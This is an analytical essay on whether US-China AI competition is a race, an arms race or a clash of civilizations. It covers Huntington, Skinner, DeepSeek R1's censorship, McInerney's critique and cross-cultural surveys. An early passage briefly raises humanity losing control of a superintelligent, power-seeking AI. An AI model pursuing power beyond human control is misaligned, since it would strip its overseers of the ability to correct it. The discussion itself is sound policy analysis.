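The fourth premise depends on how much restraint a country exercises. A developer with a six-month lead that spends one month testing a model is still five months ahead. It loses the lead only if the delay is longer than the lead, and it loses less ground if its rival also takes precautions. Chinese companies work under rules, including strict censorship of political topics, and the government has been preparing a broader AI law. Those who fear losing the race are right to worry about a long halt by the United States alone, because it could outlast the country's lead.

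Some supporters of racing want the United States to lead for the sake of safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that with a healthy lead, America could "cash in" part of it for time to make superintelligence safe, and could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed both that China would not attack before America won and that an American government would choose to use its lead this way. They see little sign that the current administration is interested in doing so.

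Rendall and colleagues go on to describe three dangers in a race to superintelligence:

- America could lose. At most one country can come first, and nothing guarantees which.
- The race could start a war. AI may shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, and it is harder to count than missiles, so each side could misjudge the other's strength. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might strike the rival's data centers, or risk a nuclear crisis to stop it.
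- Humanity could lose control. Racing leaves less time to make a superintelligent system safe.

The first danger, losing the race, is the least persuasive objection to racing, since a defender can answer that it is a reason to run faster. The risk of war is a more serious problem because it grows with what the winner stands to gain. If superintelligence would give its owner lasting dominance, the other side has a strong reason to prevent that by force. If it would not, there is less reason to race. Rendall and colleagues admit that governments may dismiss the prospect as science fiction, and that nuclear weapons would make an attack very dangerous for the attacker.

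Loss of control matters most for the idea of a race because a winner that cannot control what it has built loses along with everyone else, so the contest is no longer zero-sum. How likely this is remains uncertain. In a 2023 review quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI was a large threat to human survival or that it was no threat.

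### The review of the "AI cold war"

*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by Yujia He and Richard Heeks, reviews 62 academic publications on the phrase "AI cold war", along with reports from governments and think tanks. They trace the phrase to an October 2018 article in Wired, "The AI Cold War That Threatens Us All". They point out that "arms race" and "cold war" imply a military threat, while "AI race" and "AI competition" need not. Terms that imply such a threat are part of securitization, the process by which a speaker presents an issue as a threat to survival and an audience accepts exceptional measures against it.

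There are some good reasons to describe AI as a race between the United States and China. Much AI has both civilian and military uses, it spreads more easily than missiles do, and both countries' armed forces are investing in it. Critics reply that the description exaggerates China's strength, serves American technology firms and defense contractors, and makes it harder to collaborate on research and agree on common rules. They cite the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American officials based policy on inflated estimates of Soviet arsenals.

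Some of the critics' numbers are now out of date. One publication in the review counted 61 notable American models and 15 Chinese ones, and an index of governments' readiness for AI ranked China 23rd in 2024. A reader of either figure would not have expected Chinese models to be so close to the frontier in 2026. The critics were right that China was behind, but they made the American lead look more secure than it was.

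Their objection to dividing the world in two has held up better. By one count of firms' patents, the European Union is level with China, and the world outside America, China and Europe is ahead of both. Japan and South Korea, both American allies, have been reluctant to join fully in export controls. The Southeast Asian states have agreed to cooperate on AI with both the United States and China. The Chinese government rejects the idea of a new cold war, but it often accuses the American government of a "cold war mentality", which probably helps to keep the phrase in use. Because He and Heeks searched for the phrase itself, their review covers people who argue about a cold war better than the many who discuss AI without mentioning one.

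### The defenders' strongest case

Drexel's case for American superiority in AI doesn't depend on a race to superintelligence. He argues that the country with the better AI will have more influence over how everyone uses it, and that in several areas China's choices would be hard to reverse.

War is one of these areas. The American and Chinese armed forces both think AI could be decisive, and it is useful for nearly everything they do, from supply to choosing targets. The United States promotes rules that keep appropriate human judgment in the use of force, but Drexel expects little real cooperation from China on them. Such rules have more influence when the country proposing them also has the strongest weapons.

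Drexel's evidence on surveillance is stronger. China has built AI tools for monitoring its citizens, has a huge market for them at home, and sells them abroad through its Digital Silk Road program. A government that buys such a system gains a way to control its population that may last no matter which country leads in AI. Drexel wants democracies to offer an alternative, including a fund equal to 15% of China's estimated annual spending on such technology. He also admits that American companies often accommodate authoritarian governments, and sometimes actively support them, so American leadership alone wouldn't solve the problem.

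Drexel thinks China's weak safety culture raises the risk of catastrophic accidents more than the lack of a treaty does. If so, getting other countries to use American AI might reduce risk more than limited agreements with Beijing would. He also considers it dangerous for the two countries to be nearly equal in AI, because an uncooperative China could then draw both into a race to the bottom in ethical standards. He still supports talks on military AI and on AI in nuclear command.

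Most of Ó hÉigeartaigh's objections don't refute this argument, since Chinese surveillance exports are a problem whether or not Beijing believes in AGI. But if near-equality is dangerous, the danger already exists, because Chinese models are months behind American ones and years of chip controls haven't widened the gap much. Drexel's alternative to cooperation works only if a further push to widen the gap succeeds, and he offers no way to be sure that it would. His account of China's safety culture also needs more support than a general comparison of the two countries, given the accidents and lapses that American companies have reported in 2026.

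The contest over chips is the most concrete part of the rivalry. Schmidt and Work warned in 2021 that a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. American export controls are meant to hold China back, and China is trying to become self-reliant so that the controls no longer work, so here one government's success is the other's failure.

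*The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs by the research firm Rhodium Group, places this contest within a larger one over whose vision of world order will prevail. The United States wants to keep its technological dominance and China wants to close the gap, while many smaller powers and technology companies would prefer a world with several centers of power. None of them has a clear idea of what "winning" would mean. Rhodium also warns of a snowball effect, in which harsher American controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. The account supports the view that the stakes are high, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that America must win, since a government that can't say what winning means can't judge whether it is sacrificing too much to win.

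### Which description fits which facts

Economic competition fits the largest share of the facts. Companies in both countries cut prices, seek foreign customers, and publish or withhold models for commercial reasons. This competition has no finish line. An American firm that builds a product on a cheap Chinese model also gains from China's success.

The idea of a technology race fits the leading AI companies, most of which are American and several of which say they are trying to reach AGI. Some Chinese firms share that goal and are close behind. The idea fits the two governments less well, because the US government has not settled on a finish line and the Chinese government has not publicly entered a race to superintelligence. China's effort to make its own advanced chips has a clear target, but it is an attempt to catch up with technology that already exists.

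Military AI has the main features of an arms race. The Pentagon's budget request for AI more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, to $1.8 billion, and American officials justified the spending by pointing to China. The Chinese armed forces are preparing for what they call "intelligentized warfare", and most of the Chinese military experts in a study cited by He and Heeks believed the United States was ahead. When each side worries about the other's strength, both have a reason to spend more. But military systems are only one use of AI, and the term "arms race" doesn't fit civilian uses such as hospital chatbots.

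The Cold War is the worst comparison for the AI rivalry between the United States and China. Other countries buy from both sides, American firms run Chinese models, and the United States sells China some of the chips that it says are vital to American security. The export controls, mutual suspicion and talk of rival systems do resemble those of the Cold War.

These judgments could change quickly. The technology race and the arms race would start to merge if China began to pool its computing power under state control, if both governments hid their best models, or if the United States ended all chip sales to China because it thought superintelligence was near.

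## The claim that the race is a clash of civilizations

Some people who describe AI as a race say the United States and China can never settle their differences because they belong to different civilizations. On this view, the two countries are competing over whose values AI will spread, and values are harder to divide than a market. The idea is older than the AI rivalry, and most versions of it go back to one American political scientist.

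### Huntington's thesis

In *The Clash of Civilizations?* (1993), Samuel Huntington of Harvard predicted that culture would replace ideology as the main source of global conflict. He defined a civilization as the broadest cultural group that people identify with, short of humanity as a whole. A resident of Rome might feel Roman, Italian, Catholic and European, but "Westerner" is the broadest label. Huntington counted seven or eight civilizations: Western, Confucian, Japanese, Islamic, Hindu, Slavic-Orthodox, Latin American and possibly African. In his 1996 book he renamed the Confucian one "Sinic" and put Korea and Vietnam in it, to which Koreans and Vietnamese "might have hearty objections", according to Citizendium's *The Clash of Civilizations and the Remaking of World Order*.

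Huntington expected civilizations to clash because people can't easily change or compromise on their culture. People could switch sides in the Cold War, when the question was "Which side are you on?", but he thought they couldn't change their answer to the question that divides civilizations, "What are you?" He also thought that closer contact was making people more aware of their differences, and that Western power was driving other societies back to their own traditions.

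China was important to Huntington's thesis. He expected it to work with Islamic states against the West, mainly by trading weapons and missile technology. He described a new kind of arms competition in which one side builds up its forces and the other tries to stop the buildup, partly by controlling the sale of technology. American chip export controls fit that description fairly well, though a theory of civilizations isn't needed to explain why a country would keep useful technology from a rival.

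The article ends more mildly than its title suggests. Huntington called his claims hypotheses and denied that he wanted conflicts between civilizations. He advised the West to limit the military strength of Confucian and Islamic states in the short term, but thought that in the long term it would have to accommodate them, study their religious and philosophical assumptions, and learn to coexist. When critics complained that he had oversimplified, Huntington replied in *If Not Civilizations, What?* (1993) that serious thinking about the world requires a simplified picture of it.

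Later events went against two of his examples. He thought that Taiwan and mainland China were moving closer together because their common culture was overcoming their ideological differences, but Taiwan is now the most likely place for a war between China and the United States. He also reasoned that if civilization is what counts, violence between Russia and Ukraine should be unlikely, since both are Slavic and mainly Orthodox. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022.

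### Skinner's remarks at the State Department

The thesis reached American policy on China most openly on April 29, 2019, when Kiron Skinner, head of the State Department's internal think tank, the policy planning staff, spoke at a security forum in Washington. She described the rivalry with China as "a fight with a really different civilization and a different ideology", according to Collinson (2019), in *US-China relations*, and said that for the first time the United States would face "a great power competitor that is not Caucasian".

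The longer transcript in Denmark's *Problematic Thinking on China from the State Department's Head of Policy Planning* (2019) shows Skinner's reasoning. She regarded the Cold War as "a fight within the Western family" because Karl Marx was a German whose ideas belonged to Western thought. In her view, that shared background helped produce the Helsinki accords of 1975, in which the Soviet Union accepted human rights principles that its critics later used against it. She thought this was "not really possible with China".

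Skinner's staff were working on a "Letter X", named after the 1947 article in which the diplomat George Kennan argued for containing the Soviet Union. When the moderator asked whether she was describing Huntington's clash of civilizations, Skinner answered, "Some of those tenets, but a little bit different." The exchange appears in the Washington Free Beacon's *State Department Policy Leader Unfairly Criticized as Racist, Supporters Say*. Skinner left the department that August without having published the letter, so her remarks are better evidence of one senior official's thinking than of later American policy.

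People disagreed about whether the remarks were racist. Pastreich (2019), in *America’s Clash of Civilizations Runs Up Against China’s Dialogue of Civilizations*, saw in them the "racial essentialism" of Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Denmark, a former Pentagon official, saw no racial animus. Skinner, who is African American, said later in the same conversation that she had been thinking of how homogeneous the American foreign policy establishment was.

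Skinner's history was wrong. Japan, a great power that was not Caucasian, fought the United States in the Second World War, as even her friends conceded to the Washington Free Beacon. China's ruling party also follows Marx, whom Xi Jinping has called the "greatest thinker of modern times". If Marxism made the Soviet Union part of the Western family, it should do the same for China.

Denmark's main objection is that Skinner had accepted the Chinese Communist Party's argument that human rights are a Western idea and don't suit Chinese culture. Chinese people have repeatedly disagreed, in the protests of 1989, the Charter 08 manifesto of 2008 and the Hong Kong demonstrations of 2014. Taiwan, which shares much of the mainland's history and philosophy, is a democracy.

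### Civilizations and regimes

Many American politicians describe the rivalry as one of democracy against autocracy. This can sound much like a clash of civilizations, but a country can change its regime without changing its civilization. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, were dictatorships until the late 1980s and then became democracies. Huntington treated civilization, unlike regime, as an identity that people cannot change.

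Someone can be tough on China and still reject the civilization frame. The political scientist Minxin Pei responded to Skinner in Project Syndicate's *Is Trump's Trade War with China a Civilizational Conflict?*. He wanted a united front to defend the liberal order against a rising one-party dictatorship, but he thought that talk of Caucasian and non-Caucasian civilizations was a dangerous misconception.

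Whether the rivalry is framed as one between regimes or between civilizations affects who can join the coalition against China. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can be full members of a coalition of democracies, but only guests in a coalition of Western civilization. The regime frame fits awkwardly with US sales of advanced chips to Gulf monarchies, but it at least describes something that the Chinese government does and could stop doing. Skinner cited both a different civilization and a different ideology. Speakers who combine the two get the moral force of the complaint about dictatorship while implying that nothing could ever resolve that complaint.

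### Whether civilizations clash

Edward Said, the Palestinian American literary critic, replied to Huntington in a 2001 essay, "The Clash of Ignorance". He objected that Huntington treated civilizations as closed off from each other. Civilizations have borrowed from each other for centuries, and their members argue constantly about what their own tradition means.

The economist Amartya Sen made a related objection in *Identity and Violence* (2006). A person is a citizen, a worker, a parent, a believer and much else, and decides which of these matters most in a given situation. Huntington picks one for everybody. He classifies India as a Hindu civilization, although it has more Muslims than almost any other country. Sen also feared that telling people they have only one identity makes them easier to recruit for violence.

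Huntington anticipated part of this. He wrote that people have several levels of identity, that civilizations blend and overlap, and that their boundaries move. But his prediction requires people to put their civilization ahead of their other identities in a conflict, and neither his definition nor his examples show that they usually do.

In *Clash of Civilizations, or Realism and Liberalism Déjà Vu?*, Russett, Oneal and Cox (2000) sorted states into Huntington's eight civilizations and compared how often pairs of states got into militarized disputes between 1950 and 1992. A militarized dispute is one in which a state threatens, displays or uses force against another. They found no reliable difference between pairs from different civilizations and other pairs after accounting for distance, alliances, relative power, democracy and trade. The magazine *The Fountain* reports that the estimated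 risk was 12% higher for pairs from different civilizations, at a significance level of .30. This means that if civilization had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. Researchers usually want that figure below one in twenty.

Western states were the only group with clearly fewer disputes among themselves. Disputes between civilizations also became less common as the Cold War faded, when Huntington expected them to increase.

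Huntington (2000), in *Try Again*, answered that the study did not test his thesis, because he had written about the world after the Cold War and the Cold War took up more than 90% of the years in the data. His point about the dates is fair. Russett and colleagues replied that Huntington had used many earlier conflicts to support his case. Oneal and Russett (2004) gave a better reply in *À la recherche de la paix dans un monde d’après-guerre froide*, which extended the data to 2001. They found no sign that differences of civilization had more effect after the Cold War than during it.

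Examples of conflict between civilizations can seem to support Huntington simply because most pairs of countries come from different civilizations. *Identity and Conflict* (Gartzke and Gleditsch, 2006) found that 63% of disputes crossed a civilizational line, compared with 84% of all pairs of states. In an average year, 0.40% of pairs from different civilizations had a dispute, compared with 1.21% of pairs from the same one. Much of this difference is due to geography, since neighboring states have more disputes and tend to share a culture. Even after controlling for such factors, the paper found that violence was if anything more likely between culturally similar states.

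Not all the studies agree. At least one later analysis, covering 1816 to 2001, found that after the Cold War states from different civilizations were much more likely to fight than states from the same one. All of this work is also about the average pair of countries, so it can't rule out that culture matters a great deal between two particular ones. Anyone who makes this claim about the United States and China therefore needs evidence about those two countries.

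### The argument applied to AI

People rarely state the AI version of the thesis in full, but it needs three premises:

1. Humanity divides into a few cultures, each with stable values of its own.
2. AI systems carry the values of the people who make them.
3. The values of these cultures are incompatible, so whichever culture leads in AI will impose its own on everyone else.

East Asia is a hard test for the first premise. Huntington expected Taiwan and Singapore to join an economic bloc centered on China, and he classified Japan as a separate civilization and an "associate member of the West". In AI, Taiwan sides with the United States against China, while Japan and South Korea only partly follow U.S. export controls.

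Singapore is the strongest example for the claim that AI is a clash of civilizations. In the 1990s its leaders defended "Asian values", such as order and respect for authority, against Western critics, and it later built language models partly to avoid American bias. Yet Singapore also does business with both the United States and China and has shown no wish to join a Chinese camp. Four societies with a strong Confucian influence have ended up in quite different positions, which their alliances, governments and trade explain better than Confucianism does.

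The second premise is partly true. A model's answers depend on its training data, the instructions of the company that built it and the laws that company must obey. But "the people who make them" is ambiguous. Many researchers at American AI laboratories were born in China. Shengjia Zhao, who helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI and became chief scientist of Meta's superintelligence laboratory in 2025, earned his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing. If models took on the values of their researchers' civilizations, American models would already be partly Confucian, and nobody seems to have observed this. Employers and governments set the rules on political topics, so a researcher who would build a model that discusses certain topics in California would build one that avoids them in Beijing.

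American firms' use of Chinese open-weight models counts against the third premise. DeepSeek's R1 model came with Beijing's censorship built in. Within a month of its release, the American company Perplexity had retrained it to answer questions about censored subjects and called the result R1 1776. Anyone with the weights can do something similar. Subtler biases would be harder to find and remove, and most customers won't look for them, so a popular model could still spread its maker's assumptions. That is a reason to test models, including American ones, but it is much less than one civilization imposing its values on the rest.

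The third premise also assumes that Chinese and Western values conflict on the questions AI raises. Both governments want to keep control of AI and prevent it from helping terrorists. They disagree sharply about surveillance and free speech, as do many people within each country. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues concluded in 2020 that claims about how cultures differ over AI often rest on unexamined assumptions and "lack empirical evidence".

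### The reaction to DeepSeek R1

The release of R1 in January 2025 shows how quickly people can start to treat a product as part of a clash of civilizations. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, published the weights of the model, which reasoned about as well as OpenAI's best public one. The company had reported a training cost of $5.6 million, which was tiny by American standards. American technology shares fell sharply a week after the release.

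Some commentators called the release a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. The comparison made a company's product sound like a state's achievement, and it left out that DeepSeek had given the model away, so American engineers could study and use it the same day. Journalists had already used the phrase about China, according to McInerney's *Yellow Techno-Peril* (2024). After Google's AlphaGo program beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie at the board game Go in 2017, they called the match China's Sputnik moment.

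Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, told Wall Street analysts that "we are at war with China" and in an AI arms race. Palantir sells software to the American armed forces, so this description suited its business. Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, quotes the remark and describes how the conversation moved from war to culture. Commentators warned that Beijing would gain influence over cultural norms, and some concluded that the United States should drop safeguards to stay ahead.

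Their best evidence was that R1 refused to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. Povolny replied by comparing R1 with Google's Gemini, which in January 2025 would list Xi Jinping's human rights abuses but wouldn't answer similar questions about Benjamin Netanyahu, the Israeli prime minister. Gemini later stopped answering questions about any political figure. American companies also decide what their models will discuss, and don't have to explain why.

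The two cases are less alike than Povolny's comparison implies. Google chose its policy, and an American who dislikes it can use another chatbot or read a newspaper. Chinese law forbids both DeepSeek and its domestic competitors to answer. But this is a difference between political systems. A chatbot built in Taiwan for people who speak Chinese and grew up with the same classics could answer the question. R1's refusal to answer is therefore good evidence for the regime frame but almost none for the civilization frame.

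Povolny also doubted the facts behind the panic. The $5.6 million probably covered a single training run and not the research before it, and DeepSeek may have trained R1 partly on the output of OpenAI's models. Both sides had reasons to let the story grow. The Chinese government wanted to advertise China's technical strength, and the Trump administration and its allies in the technology industry wanted support for huge investments. Povolny's own explanation, that profit is "truly driving" the arms race, is also too simple. It fits Palantir better than it fits security officials who own no shares, and countries would compete over chips even if nobody talked about civilizations.

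### Civilization in Chinese official language

Chinese officials talk about civilizations even more than American ones do, but they usually describe a dialogue between them. Two weeks after Skinner spoke, Xi Jinping told a conference on Asian civilizations in Beijing that it was foolish to think one's own race and civilization superior. That month, Pastreich contrasted American talk of a clash with Chinese talk of a dialogue. In March 2023 Xi launched the Global Civilization Initiative, which calls on countries to respect the diversity of civilizations and not to impose their own values or models on others.

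This language is friendlier than Skinner's, but it also divides humanity into civilizations with values of their own. That is useful to the Chinese government, because if every civilization has its own values, a foreigner who criticizes censorship in China is imposing Western ones, and a Chinese citizen who does so is being un-Chinese. Hal Brands, an American historian who wants the United States to win the competition, warned in 2019 that the clash of civilizations model supports Beijing's strategy better than Washington's.

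When Chinese officials write about AI, they often use "civilization" in the singular. The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for AI to develop in ways that serve the "progress of human civilization". The singular implies one civilization that includes everyone, which suits an appeal for cooperation on joint rules. The government also uses the plural, which is useful for resisting criticism.

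Some Chinese scholars explain China's AI policy through its ancient traditions. Liu and Tan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Authority*, start from the ideal of the sage-king, a wise and virtuous ruler who guides society toward *datong* (the "Great Union"), an age of harmony. They argue that this tradition leads Chinese people to see technical progress as a path to the ideal society and a strong state as its proper guide. They conclude that China's AI program is "driven less by global dominance than inward-looking self-actualization".

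Liu and Tan's conclusion fits the evidence that Beijing is not racing to superintelligence, but their explanation is weak. They themselves divide Chinese technology policy since 1949 into three very different periods: military industry on the Soviet model, market reform, and the present focus on security. A tradition thousands of years old was present in all three, so it can't explain why policy changed. Mao, who shaped the first period, was a fierce critic of traditional Chinese philosophy.

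American writers have used the same tradition to explain why China is dangerous. In 2019 Craig Smith, a journalist who worked with the US National Security Commission on AI, traced China's advantage in AI to Confucius. He argued that respect for hierarchy lets the government collect data freely from citizens who accept this "with a docility that surprises Western observers". Liu and Tan admire this tradition and Smith fears it, but all three treat 1.4 billion people as if they think alike.

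Dreyer's *After The AI Revolution* uses the idea of civilizations without a clash. It compares AI to a prism that will separate American and Chinese civilization. In this account, Americans will use AI to explore the frontiers of knowledge, and China will use it to bring doctors and teachers, in the form of software, to villages that have too few. Dreyer, an editor based in Shanghai, thinks it is "not quite accurate" to say the two countries' AI systems compete directly. This view is more generous to both countries, and it draws attention to how people use AI, which talk of a race tends to hide. However, a shortage of village doctors is enough to explain an interest in automated diagnosis, without any difference between civilizations. Dreyer also asks which civilization the United States represents, and whether it is the same one that is building AI in San Francisco, but doesn't find an answer.

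### McInerney's "Yellow Techno-Peril"

McInerney's article is the fullest study of how AI competition is framed as a clash of civilizations. In 2022 and 2023, as a fellow of the AI Now Institute, McInerney set up eight daily Google alerts for phrases such as "AI arms race" and "China US tech competition", skimmed the headlines, and added relevant articles, mainly from American media, to a timeline. The article closely examines the language of these pieces and of official reports. McInerney looks for racial assumptions in the language rather than for racist speakers, and a speaker can repeat such an assumption without ill will.

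This method is good for showing that a way of speaking exists and how it works. It can't show how common that way of speaking is, because McInerney chose the examples and didn't count the articles that lacked such language. The article also doesn't cover how China actually uses AI or how talk of a race affects Chinese politics.

Its first argument is that American commentators present the AI race as a contest between opposed civilizations, and that this rules out more cooperative alternatives. Rivals who merely want different things can bargain, but not if each is by nature a threat to the other, because then any progress by one is a loss for the other. Smith's remarks about Confucius are one example of this framing. Richard Moore, a three-star Air Force general, gave another in 2023 when he suggested that American military AI would be more ethical than its rivals' because "our society is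 a Judeo-Christian society, and we have a moral compass". The Pentagon used zero-sum reasoning in a 2017 report, arguing that if the United States let China have the same technologies at the same time, it might lose its superiority and even hand it to China.

Other examples are less convincing. The National Security Commission called the rivalry a "value competition", and its chair, Eric Schmidt, wanted AI built with "American values". McInerney reads both phrases as civilizational. But the Commission was mostly writing about authoritarian government, and Schmidt's example of an American value was opposition to discrimination, which people anywhere can share. (McInerney points out that the United States has hardly lived up to it.) McInerney also suggests that one commentator's remark that Sputnik woke America's "animal spirits" echoes race science. But the phrase is best known from the economist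 John Maynard Keynes, who used it for the confidence that makes people invest.

The second argument is that the AI arms race revives two older ways of portraying Asians. The Yellow Peril is the fear, widespread in Europe and America from the late 19th century, that Asian people would overrun or dominate the West. Those who spread it made little distinction between a country's government, culture, workers and emigrants. Techno-Orientalism is the portrayal of Asia and Asians as technologically advanced but inhuman, imitative or menacing. The scholars David Morley and Kevin Robins coined the term in 1995 to describe Western anxiety about Japan, whose cars and electronics were then beating American ones. The idea builds on *Orientalism* (1978), in which Said argued that Western scholars had invented a backward and passive East that made the West feel modern by comparison. McInerney calls the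 combination the "Yellow Techno-Peril".

McInerney supports this with what happened to people of Asian descent in the United States:

- In Detroit in 1982 two white autoworkers beat Vincent Chin to death. They blamed Japanese competition for the loss of American jobs. Chin was a Chinese American draftsman.
- In 2018 the Justice Department began its China Initiative against economic espionage. The director of the FBI described China as a "whole-of-society" threat. An investigation by MIT Technology Review found that the program had grown to include cases with any connection to China, and that 88% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. The department ended it in 2022.
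- In 2021 three Republican senators introduced the Secure Campus Act, which would have denied Chinese citizens visas for graduate study in science and technology. It failed, but in a Pew survey 55% of Americans supported limits on Chinese students.

The Chin case shows that anger at a foreign industry can end in violence against someone with no link to it. It happened four decades ago and had nothing to do with AI, so it is more a warning than evidence about the present. The China Initiative is a closer parallel, though the 88% figure doesn't prove racial profiling by itself, because a program aimed at Chinese espionage will mostly investigate people with ties to China, many of whom have Chinese ancestry. The program's drift from spying to any connection with China is stronger evidence.

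Talk of the Yellow Peril has also affected relations between states. The political scientist Steven Ward describes its effect on Japan in Good Authority's *Because China isn't 'Caucasian'* (2019). San Francisco segregated Japanese schoolchildren in 1906, California barred Japanese people from owning land in 1913, and Congress ended Japanese immigration in 1924. Japan asked for a racial equality clause in the League of Nations charter and didn't get it. When the League condemned Japan's invasion of Manchuria, many Japanese leaders took this as more proof of prejudice. The episode strengthened the hard-liners, and Japan left the League in 1933. Ward worries that China, which remembers a century in which Western powers treated it as uncivilized, could react the same way.

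### Criticizing a government or a people

The obvious reply to McInerney is that the Chinese government does use AI for surveillance and repression, above all against the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, and that saying so isn't racist. Many of the government's victims and critics are Chinese. If every warning about Chinese AI counted as Yellow Peril talk, the government could dismiss them all as racist.

McInerney accepts this in principle. In an earlier essay, McInerney calls concern about Chinese surveillance "urgent and necessary", and the 2024 article recommends that critics explain such policies by political and economic incentives rather than inherent culture. In practice, McInerney sometimes treats legitimate concern as prejudice. The article cites the Commission's sentence that China's "plans, resources, and progress should concern all Americans" as an example of the Yellow Peril, but a citizen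 can reasonably worry about what a powerful rival government plans to do.

In most cases, two questions show whether a criticism is about what someone did or about what people are (Huntington's question). The first is whether the criticism would lapse if the government or company changed its conduct. The second is whether it spares Chinese people who had no part in that conduct. The criticism is about conduct if both answers are yes, and about the people themselves if both are no.

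| Claim or proposal | Lapses if conduct changes | Spares people who took no part |
|---|---|---|
| The Chinese government uses AI to monitor Uyghurs | Yes | Yes |
| R1 will not discuss Tiananmen Square | Yes | Yes |
| Moonshot trained its model on the answers of American ones | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese engineers can only copy | No | No |
| Chinese people accept surveillance because of Confucius | No | No |
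| China is a special threat because it is not Caucasian | No | No |
| No Chinese citizen should get a visa to study AI | Possibly | No |

An accusation can be free of national bias and still be false, so Anthropic's accusation against Moonshot needs evidence like any other. A true claim can also be made selectively. Someone who objects when a Chinese company sells facial recognition to an authoritarian government, but not when an American company does, is probably objecting to something other than facial recognition.

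Student visas are the hardest case. Supporters of a ban on Chinese students can point out that Chinese law obliges citizens to assist the state's intelligence work. This argument is not racial, because it covers Chinese citizens of any ethnicity, excludes Chinese Americans, and would no longer apply if China repealed the law. But a total ban still treats every student as an agent because of what a few might do. The government could deal with most of the risk by screening applicants for their employer, their funding and the sensitivity of their research, and still admit the other students.

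## Whether Chinese and Western views of AI differ

The idea that AI is a clash between East and West depends on the claim that Chinese and Western people want different things from AI. This claim is testable, and researchers have compared the views of the public, experts, governments and companies. Any two countries differ a little, so a difference between China and the West supports the idea only if it concerns what people want and is larger than the differences among Western countries or among Asian ones.

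### Public opinion

Chinese people are much more hopeful about AI than Americans. In the 2026 AI Monitor, an annual survey by the polling company Ipsos, 85% of respondents in China said that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks. The figure was 38% in the United States, 44% in Western Europe and 55% worldwide (Malay Mail, 2026). The survey may exaggerate the gap, because Ipsos polls mainly online, which in China favors educated city dwellers, and because some people may hesitate to criticize a technology that their government promotes. These problems are unlikely to explain the whole 47-point difference between China and the United States.

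People in several other Asian countries are nearly as excited about AI as people in China. Ipsos (2026) found that 83% of people in China were excited about AI, as were 79% in India, 77% in Thailand, 76% in Indonesia and 74% in South Korea. These countries have different religions, governments and histories. People in India and Thailand were also far more nervous about AI (63% and 61%) than people in China. Perhaps people in fast-growing economies are hopeful because they have seen new technology make them richer, though this explanation fits South Korea less well, since it has been rich for decades.

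People can be excited about AI without trusting it. In China, 79% of respondents told Ipsos they did not always trust AI tools but used them anyway, the highest share among the Asia-Pacific economies compared. Australia had the lowest, at 52%. The question combines distrust with use, so part of the gap may be because fewer Australians use AI.

These surveys mostly measure what people expect from AI, and people with different expectations may want the same things. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases and someone who expects it to destroy jobs may both want diseases cured and jobs preserved.

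The West is also less united than the idea of a clash between East and West implies. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China, so the gap in trust between the two Western powers was wider than the gap between the United States and China.

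### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched in June 2016, compared values more directly. Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose whom it should kill. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, and swerving would kill the three passengers, one of them a boy. Each session had 13 dilemmas, which together varied nine factors, including the number, age, sex and social status of the possible victims.

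*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyzed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. About 2.3 million people contributed to the main analysis, according to the paper's supplement. Worldwide, people most strongly preferred to save humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an old one.

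A computer then grouped 130 countries by the similarity of their answers into three clusters that the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern. The Eastern countries had a much weaker preference for saving the young. Awad and colleagues connect this to respect for older people in collectivist cultures, and warn that such differences could hinder universal rules for machines. They also found that countries whose cultures differed more from that of the United States, as measured by the World Values Survey, tended to give answers that differed more from American ones (a correlation of 0.49). Culture therefore seems to affect what people want from a machine, which partly supports the civilization frame.

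The clusters match the East-West divide poorly, though. The Eastern cluster includes China, Japan and Taiwan, but also Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, which Huntington placed in a different civilization. France is in the Southern cluster with Latin America. Kenya and South Africa are in the Western one, according to Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save*.

Countries within the Eastern cluster also differ. Quartz reports that Japan ranked first in the world for sparing pedestrians over passengers, Norway 13th and China 116th. On sparing people who cross legally, China ranked 9th and India 97th. Rankings can make small differences look large, especially for the preference for sparing pedestrians, which was weak everywhere. But the same caution applies to rankings that put China far from the West.

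Most of the differences between clusters were of degree, though retellings can miss this. The researchers found a weaker preference for sparing the young over the old in Eastern countries, which Deng misreported in the South China Morning Post as Chinese people being likely to spare the old over the young.

The Moral Machine experiment has other limits. Its participants volunteered, so they were probably more interested in technology than their neighbors, and its dilemmas left out the uncertainty of real accidents. More importantly, it didn't cover dangers that cross borders, and countries don't need to agree on how to program cars for crashes. China could program its cars to treat all ages alike and France could program its cars to favor children without either country endangering the other.

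### Experts on extreme risks

In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) compared what prominent people in the two countries had said about the worst dangers of advanced AI. They searched in Chinese for terms such as "general artificial intelligence", "existential risk" and "alignment", and in English for similar statements, many from congressional hearings. They prioritized officials, senior academics and people at leading AI companies.

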